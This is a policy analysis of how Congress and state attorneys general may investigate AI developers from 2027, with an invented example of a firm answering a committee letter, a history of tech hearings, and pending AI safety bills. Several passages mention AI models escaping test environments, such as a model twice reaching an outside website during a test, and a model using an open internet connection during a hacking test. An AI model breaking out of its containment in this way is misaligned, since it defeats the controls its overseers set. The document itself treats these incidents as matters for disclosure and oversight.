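A consistent account can also be wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both revised what they had said about their security incidents in 2026. A company that finds an error has to correct it everywhere it appears, even though the correction will look inconsistent for a while.

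State attorneys general matter more after the November elections. According to WilmerHale's *2026 State Attorney General Elections* (2026), Democrats took the office from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Morrison Foerster listed only four of these states, leaving out Ohio. The closest race may have been in Kansas, where Chris Mann won by about 6,900 votes in an election with 1.119 million voters (Carpenter, *Kansas officials certify November election outcomes after close-race audits tweak totals*, 2026).

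WilmerHale counts 29 Democratic attorneys general to 22 Republicans after these wins. Alaska would add another Democrat, because its incoming Democratic governor has announced a replacement for the Republican administration's attorney general. NPR's *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (2026) estimates that about seven in ten Americans will live in a state with a Democratic attorney general.

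WilmerHale found "a degree of AI skepticism" among many of the new attorneys general, and an interest in utility costs among nearly all of them. They may have less influence over how developers test their most powerful models. Troutman Pepper Locke, another law firm, notes that attorneys general enforce the frontier AI laws in California and Illinois, while New York's financial regulator enforces that state's law. None of those states changed party. The new attorneys general are more likely to rely on general consumer protection law, in cases about chatbots or prices.

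Cases of that kind can be very large, often have support from both parties, and can end in settlement terms that no congressional committee could impose. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general demanded that 13 technology companies test their chatbots for safety and issue warnings, according to Law360's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*. In August 2026, 52 attorneys general announced a settlement with Meta over harm to children on its platforms. Meta denied the allegations but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, change its products for teenagers and accept an independent auditor, according to *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

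### Example: a letter in mid-January

The company and events in this example are invented. On Friday 15 January 2027, the chair of a House committee writes to an AI developer with 400 employees and asks for all records of its safety tests from the past three years by 29 January. The developer has 120 test reports, about 30 million transcripts of test runs, and the messages of 40 people who worked on the tests. It has no federal contracts, so Trump's order to contractors doesn't apply.

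Two weeks is a realistic deadline, since House Democrats gave OpenAI the same time in August, as Stanciuc reported.

On the first day, the company's chief lawyer starts a legal hold, and engineers switch off automatic deletion of logs and chats. One person phones the committee's staff to confirm that the letter has arrived, but doesn't describe the records yet. The following Monday is a public holiday, so the "first 72 hours" that Quinn Emanuel tells companies to rehearse fall on a long weekend. A company that has rehearsed will know who can find the logs on a Saturday. The company also sends employees a notice telling them what to keep, which should state that they are free to talk to Congress or a regulator.

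In the first week, lawyers and engineers write a timeline and compare it with the company's public statements. On Wednesday they find a message from March 2026 in which a test engineer said a model had twice reached an outside website and asked whether this should go in the test report. Nobody answered, and the published report said the model had stayed inside its test environment.

The company also asks committee staff what they most want to know. Gibson Dunn's *Congressional Investigations in the 119th Congress* (2026) lists purposes for investigations that range from advancing legislation to bolstering a member's political agenda. A chair drafting a bill on testing may be satisfied with the test reports and a few hours with an engineer, but one who wants a public example of a careless company will ask for internal messages.

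In the first month, the company delivers the 120 reports by the deadline, with a list of what will follow. In February it sends the full logs of the March test and the messages of the six people closest to it. It corrects the published report at the same time, so that customers and state officials don't first hear of the error from the committee.

This is the negotiated course. The company had two others.

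| Choice | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Produce everything | It is harder to accuse the company of hiding something | It may expose customers' data or ways to attack real systems, in a mass of files that staff can't read |
| Negotiate | The committee gets the most useful records first | Staff may see it as stalling, and the chair can end the talks |
| Decline | The records stay private for now, since a letter has no legal force | The chair may issue a subpoena and tell the press why |

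The firms generally prefer negotiation, and Morrison Foerster considers a refusal to engage "rarely a sound strategy". Law360's *Congressional Probes Raise Legal, 'Reputational' Risks* quotes experts who call it risky to count on a pardon from Trump or on his Justice Department not prosecuting contempt. Refusal is riskier still in this example, because the engineer who wrote the March message could send it to the committee. But if the company negotiated and proposed search dates chosen to leave out March 2026, investigators could treat the proposal as evidence of obstruction.

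In April the committee invites the chief executive to a hearing. Lawyers usually prepare a witness with practice questions and tend to prefer "I don't recall" to a guess, since a false answer can be a crime. But repeating "I don't recall", as Jensen Huang did, can embarrass a witness. The chief executive would do better to read the records before testifying. If a member brings up the March message, the best answer is probably that the engineer was right, the company left the problem out of its report, and it has since corrected the report.

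### What the advice leaves out

Lawyers have to protect their clients, so the firms write about how an investigation could harm a company. They write much less about what the public could learn from it, or about employees who think their employer is being unsafe.

Several firms remind companies that a committee may publish their internal messages. Morgan Lewis tells clients to review "internal communication practices" with this in mind. The firm doesn't tell anyone to hide a problem, but engineers who hear this advice may decide not to put a worry in writing. Nobody appears to have measured this effect at AI companies, but there is some evidence of it at other technology companies. In 2024 a federal judge in an antitrust case criticised Google for training employees to avoid certain words and to copy lawyers into messages that didn't need them. In 2025 current and former Meta employees told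 Congress that company lawyers had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. The documents they provided reportedly included advice to involve lawyers or to avoid words such as "illegal". Meta denied suppressing research.

This kind of caution could be dangerous in AI testing. When OpenAI's leaders dealt with a security problem in July, they didn't know the significance of what staff had seen in May. If staff report such things only to lawyers, or only by phone, the people planning the next test are even less likely to find out. Deleting logs sooner would also hide problems. Anthropic found its January break-in by searching old records in August, so a rule that deleted test logs after 90 days would have erased the evidence.

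Congressional scrutiny could also improve companies' records. An engineer who expects a committee to read those records has a good reason to put a warning in writing, because the message is evidence of who knew about the danger. The effect may depend on what happens to the first companies that hand over candid records.

So far, the incentives to disclose problems are mixed at best. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found a problem of its own. After Anthropic disclosed it, the company received letters from Congress and a Federal Trade Commission subpoena. The commission hasn't said that it subpoenaed Google, which kept quiet until the press found out. A lawyer thinking only of the client might conclude that keeping quiet was the better strategy.

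Whistleblowers can partly make up for this. According to people involved in the negotiations, cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, an Anthropic researcher's resignation over safety fears was a large part of the motivation for a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety. But speaking up can cost employees money. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company.

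California's frontier AI law protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general or to "a federal authority". It is unclear whether a congressional committee counts as one.

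## What have earlier investigations of technology companies changed?

Congress has investigated large technology companies repeatedly since 2018. These inquiries have embarrassed executives, helped lawyers and regulators, and contributed to a few narrow laws. None has led to a comprehensive federal law on privacy, competition or AI.

The table compares five well-known cases. The last column lists what came afterwards, which the inquiry did not necessarily cause.

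| Inquiry | Length | What Congress received | What the public learned | What followed, up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | Two days of hearings, then written answers | Voluntary testimony and over 1,000 pages of answers | Some app developers kept access to users' data past Facebook's own deadline | A $5 billion settlement with the FTC; no federal privacy law |
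| House antitrust inquiry, 2019–2020 | 16 months | About 1.3 million documents; seven hearings | What executives wrote privately about their rivals | Two minor laws; lawsuits with mixed results |
| Facebook's internal research, 2021 | About three months of hearings | Tens of thousands of pages from a former employee | Facebook had evidence that Instagram harmed some teenagers | State lawsuits and a large settlement; no federal law on platform design |
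| Sam Altman of OpenAI, May 2023 | One hearing, about three hours | Voluntary testimony | Altman favoured licensing powerful models | Voluntary promises, and an executive order that Trump later revoked |
| Social media chief executives, January 2024 | One hearing, about four hours | Five witnesses, three of them under subpoena; some emails | Meta had turned down a request for more child-safety staff | A narrow law on reporting child exploitation |

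### Where did the new evidence come from?

In April 2018 nearly 100 members of Congress questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Each had four or five minutes, which left little time to pursue an evasive answer. Journalists had already revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained Facebook users' data without their permission. A week before the hearings, Facebook had estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Facebook provided the most useful new facts in June, in 747 pages of written answers to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It disclosed that it had given about 60 app developers extra time to use data about people's friends, after the date when it had said this access would end.

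The House antitrust subcommittee spent more than a year studying Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google and reading their records before it questioned their chief executives together in July 2020. Its staff interviewed more than 240 people, including competitors and former employees. The companies provided most of the records on request, although the committee threatened to subpoena Jeff Bezos when Amazon would not commit to having him testify. When Mark Zuckerberg appeared, members could quote his 2012 emails, in which he discussed buying Instagram partly to neutralise a competitor.

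In August 2021, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked Facebook about its research on children's mental health, and its reply did not include the studies. Frances Haugen, who had recently left the company, then gave Congress copies of them. In one study, about a third of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Like the two senators, a committee that writes to an AI developer in January won't be able to request by name a document that it doesn't know exists.

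Altman's 2023 hearing had no such material, and members learned little about what OpenAI knew of its own models. Altman advised Congress to create an agency to license models above a certain level of capability, and one senator asked whether he would be qualified to run it. Altman's advice had changed by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be "disastrous".

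The Senate Judiciary Committee had to subpoena the heads of Discord, Snap and X to testify at its January 2024 hearing on children's online safety. People mostly remember the hearing for Mark Zuckerberg's apology to parents in the audience, but senators also published emails about a 2021 request at Meta for more child-safety staff, which the company's leaders had not funded.

In these five cases, hearings revealed the most when someone had obtained internal records beforehand. That is almost true by definition, since a committee without new records has little to reveal. Other factors may also have mattered. The antitrust inquiry had documents, but it also had 16 months, a narrow subject and some Republican support. No chair can plan for a leak like Haugen's. All five cases are also famous, and some forgotten inquiries may have collected many documents and achieved nothing. It is sensible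 for a committee to read the records before calling the chief executive, but five cases aren't enough to show how much this improves the odds.

### Why did so few laws follow?

The House antitrust inquiry led to little legislation, even though it produced far more evidence than the other investigations and a 450-page report with detailed recommendations. House Judiciary approved six bills in June 2021. Those that would have restricted how the largest platforms treat their competitors never became law. Two others passed in December 2022 as part of a spending package. One raised the fees for reviewing large mergers, and the other made it easier for state attorneys general to keep antitrust cases in the courts they choose. *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026) says the country got no new antitrust legislation at all. That slightly overstates the failure, but neither law did much about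 the problems in the report.

Privacy and child safety bills came closer to becoming law. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a privacy bill 53 to 2, but it never reached the House floor, largely because California's leaders feared it would override their state's stronger rules. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make platforms protect minors from certain harms, 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it. According to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the parties were divided over whether this bill and a children's privacy bill should override state law. The House passed its own package in June 2026, but in November Newton still described the Kids Online Safety Act as stalled.

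Hearings cannot settle whether federal law should override state law, because members can agree on what a company did wrong and still disagree on that question.

Agencies and courts did more than Congress. The FTC was already investigating Facebook when Zuckerberg testified in 2018, and it settled with the company the next year. The Justice Department sued Google two weeks after the antitrust report came out, but it had also begun investigating earlier. A judge found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but refused in 2025 to make it sell its Chrome browser. The FTC's case against Meta failed in November 2025, partly because the judge thought Meta now had to compete with TikTok. Zuckerberg's emails about why he wanted Instagram in 2012 couldn't prove that Meta had a monopoly 13 years later. The FTC has appealed.

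Haugen's documents probably had the largest effect. About six weeks after she testified, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram, and many of them later sued. That litigation led to Meta's August 2026 settlement, which, as Newton points out, includes limits on teenagers' use that Congress never managed to pass. Juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico have also found against social media companies.

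The REPORT Act, which requires platforms to report more kinds of child exploitation, became law within months of the January 2024 hearing, but the Senate had passed it before the hearing. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. That law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

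A Senate subcommittee's investigation of Backpage, an advertising site that fought its subpoena, is the best counterexample. In April 2018, 15 months after the subcommittee's report, Trump signed a law that made it easier to sue or prosecute websites for helping sex traffickers. The inquiry focused on one company and a serious crime, and it obtained internal records. The law's value is disputed. The government had seized Backpage days before Trump signed the law, and congressional auditors found in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new offence only once.

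### Will 2027 be different?

If committees use hearings to build the record for legislation, as WilmerHale expects, Democrats have an advantage they lacked in 2018 because members have already drafted detailed bills. For example, members could use a hearing on the 2026 break-ins to test whether a particular reporting rule would have helped. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and the main sponsor of one of the bills, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that Congress should act before the 2028 election because the next president will inherit whatever it builds.

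Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, is less hopeful. Newton says Congress was "performatively furious" at social media companies for about four years from 2018, and thinks it failed partly because members never agreed on a goal. Some wanted better privacy and others wanted less propaganda or less bullying, and members asked Zuckerberg about all of these whatever the hearing was about. AI raises at least as many issues, and Greg Casar's letter about the break-ins already also raised job losses.

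Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, puts more of the blame on lobbying. *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures* (Haven, 2026) cites the AI Insight Forums, a series of private Senate meetings with AI executives, researchers and campaigners in 2023. Haven took part in one. The forums led to a 2024 "roadmap" that mostly advised committees to consider various concerns. Haven expects AI companies to spend heavily on winning back Democrats and to present weak rules as reasonable compromises.

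Newton's explanation fits the 2018 hearings well, but the antitrust inquiry had a clear goal and its main bills still failed. Haven's explanation accounts for that failure better, since the companies lobbied hard against those bills. TikTok lobbied hard too, yet Congress passed a law in 2024 to ban it unless its Chinese owner sold it, though Newton notes that nobody enforced the ban. A company's opponents may need both a specific demand and enough votes in both parties, which Congress had against TikTok and Backpage.

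Some Democrats share these worries. In September, Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote "We failed on social media (and still are)" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). That month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Republicans controlled the floor then, so the change of majority removes that particular obstacle.

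The 2028 presidential election could give Democrats a reason to keep pursuing the issue. King & Spalding expects Democratic investigations to develop issues that will "resonate politically" in that race. A member who wants to campaign against AI companies may be less interested in a modest law that Trump would sign. But a record that Congress builds for a campaign could still help whoever writes a law in 2029.

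### Could hearings make companies less open?

AI developers publish much that no federal law requires, including test results and accounts of their own failures. If members of Congress use every disclosure to attack the company that made it, companies may publish less. Partisan hearings could make this worse, because a company that answers one party's questions may anger the other, which currently controls federal contracts and export licences.

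The evidence for this is suggestive at best. In 2025 The Washington Post reported that Meta had tightened its rules on sensitive research, including research on children, about six weeks after Haugen's leak. But Haugen had support from both parties, so if Meta became more secretive because of the leak, it was reacting more to exposure than to partisanship.

The House Judiciary Committee's inquiry under Republican Jim Jordan, which began in 2023, is a better example of a partisan investigation. It examined whether technology companies and researchers had helped the government censor conservatives. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied false claims about elections, faced subpoenas and lawsuits, and lost most of its staff in 2024. Stanford denied that it was closing the observatory but complained that congressional investigations were discouraging research. The observatory was a university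 group with limited money for lawyers, so a company like OpenAI might react differently.

If a law required disclosure, companies' willingness to disclose would matter less. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups made this argument to Senate leaders in September, writing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, independent audits.

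### What would the pending bills make companies disclose?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would turn some of what committees now ask for into routine reporting. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

**The FRONTIER Act** has the most detailed public summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), but it describes the July version, which Trahan has since revised. Under that version, large developers would publish a safety framework and a redacted report of a yearly independent audit. All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and notify a Commerce Department official of critical safety incidents. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. Trahan says the revised bill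 also covers near misses and gives independent evaluators access inside the largest labs.

The near misses could matter a lot. The July version counts "loss of control" as a critical incident, but a company could argue that a model was still under control when it used an open internet connection during a hacking test. The company would have a harder time denying that this was a near miss.

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a company to give the regulator enough evidence to win approval before releasing an advanced model. This is close to what Altman suggested in 2023. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on independent organisations to check the models.

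The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally. These tests could cover research prototypes like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. But Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

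Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, incident reports would go to the Commerce Department and to state attorneys general who asked for them, rather than to the public. A congressional committee might still have to demand the reports, and would then depend on the administration to hand them over.

The long-running dispute over whether federal law should override state law has already affected these bills. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on the same subjects, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) presented it as a way to prevent a patchwork of state laws. None of the three bills would now override stronger state laws. Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who likes that it leaves room for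 her state's own safeguards.

Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11, plus about 30 House Republicans. A veto isn't certain. According to Newton, Shakeel Hashim predicted that a bill on frontier models would pass in early 2027 and that Trump might sign it. Hashim and colleagues add that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does, and that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Trump may still prefer rules he can relax for a particular company to a law he can't.

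Democrats could also attach an AI bill to one that Trump needs, such as a defence or spending bill. Congress passed the two antitrust laws of 2022 in a spending package and the TikTok law in a foreign aid package. Trump could veto such a package, but he would lose the rest of it.
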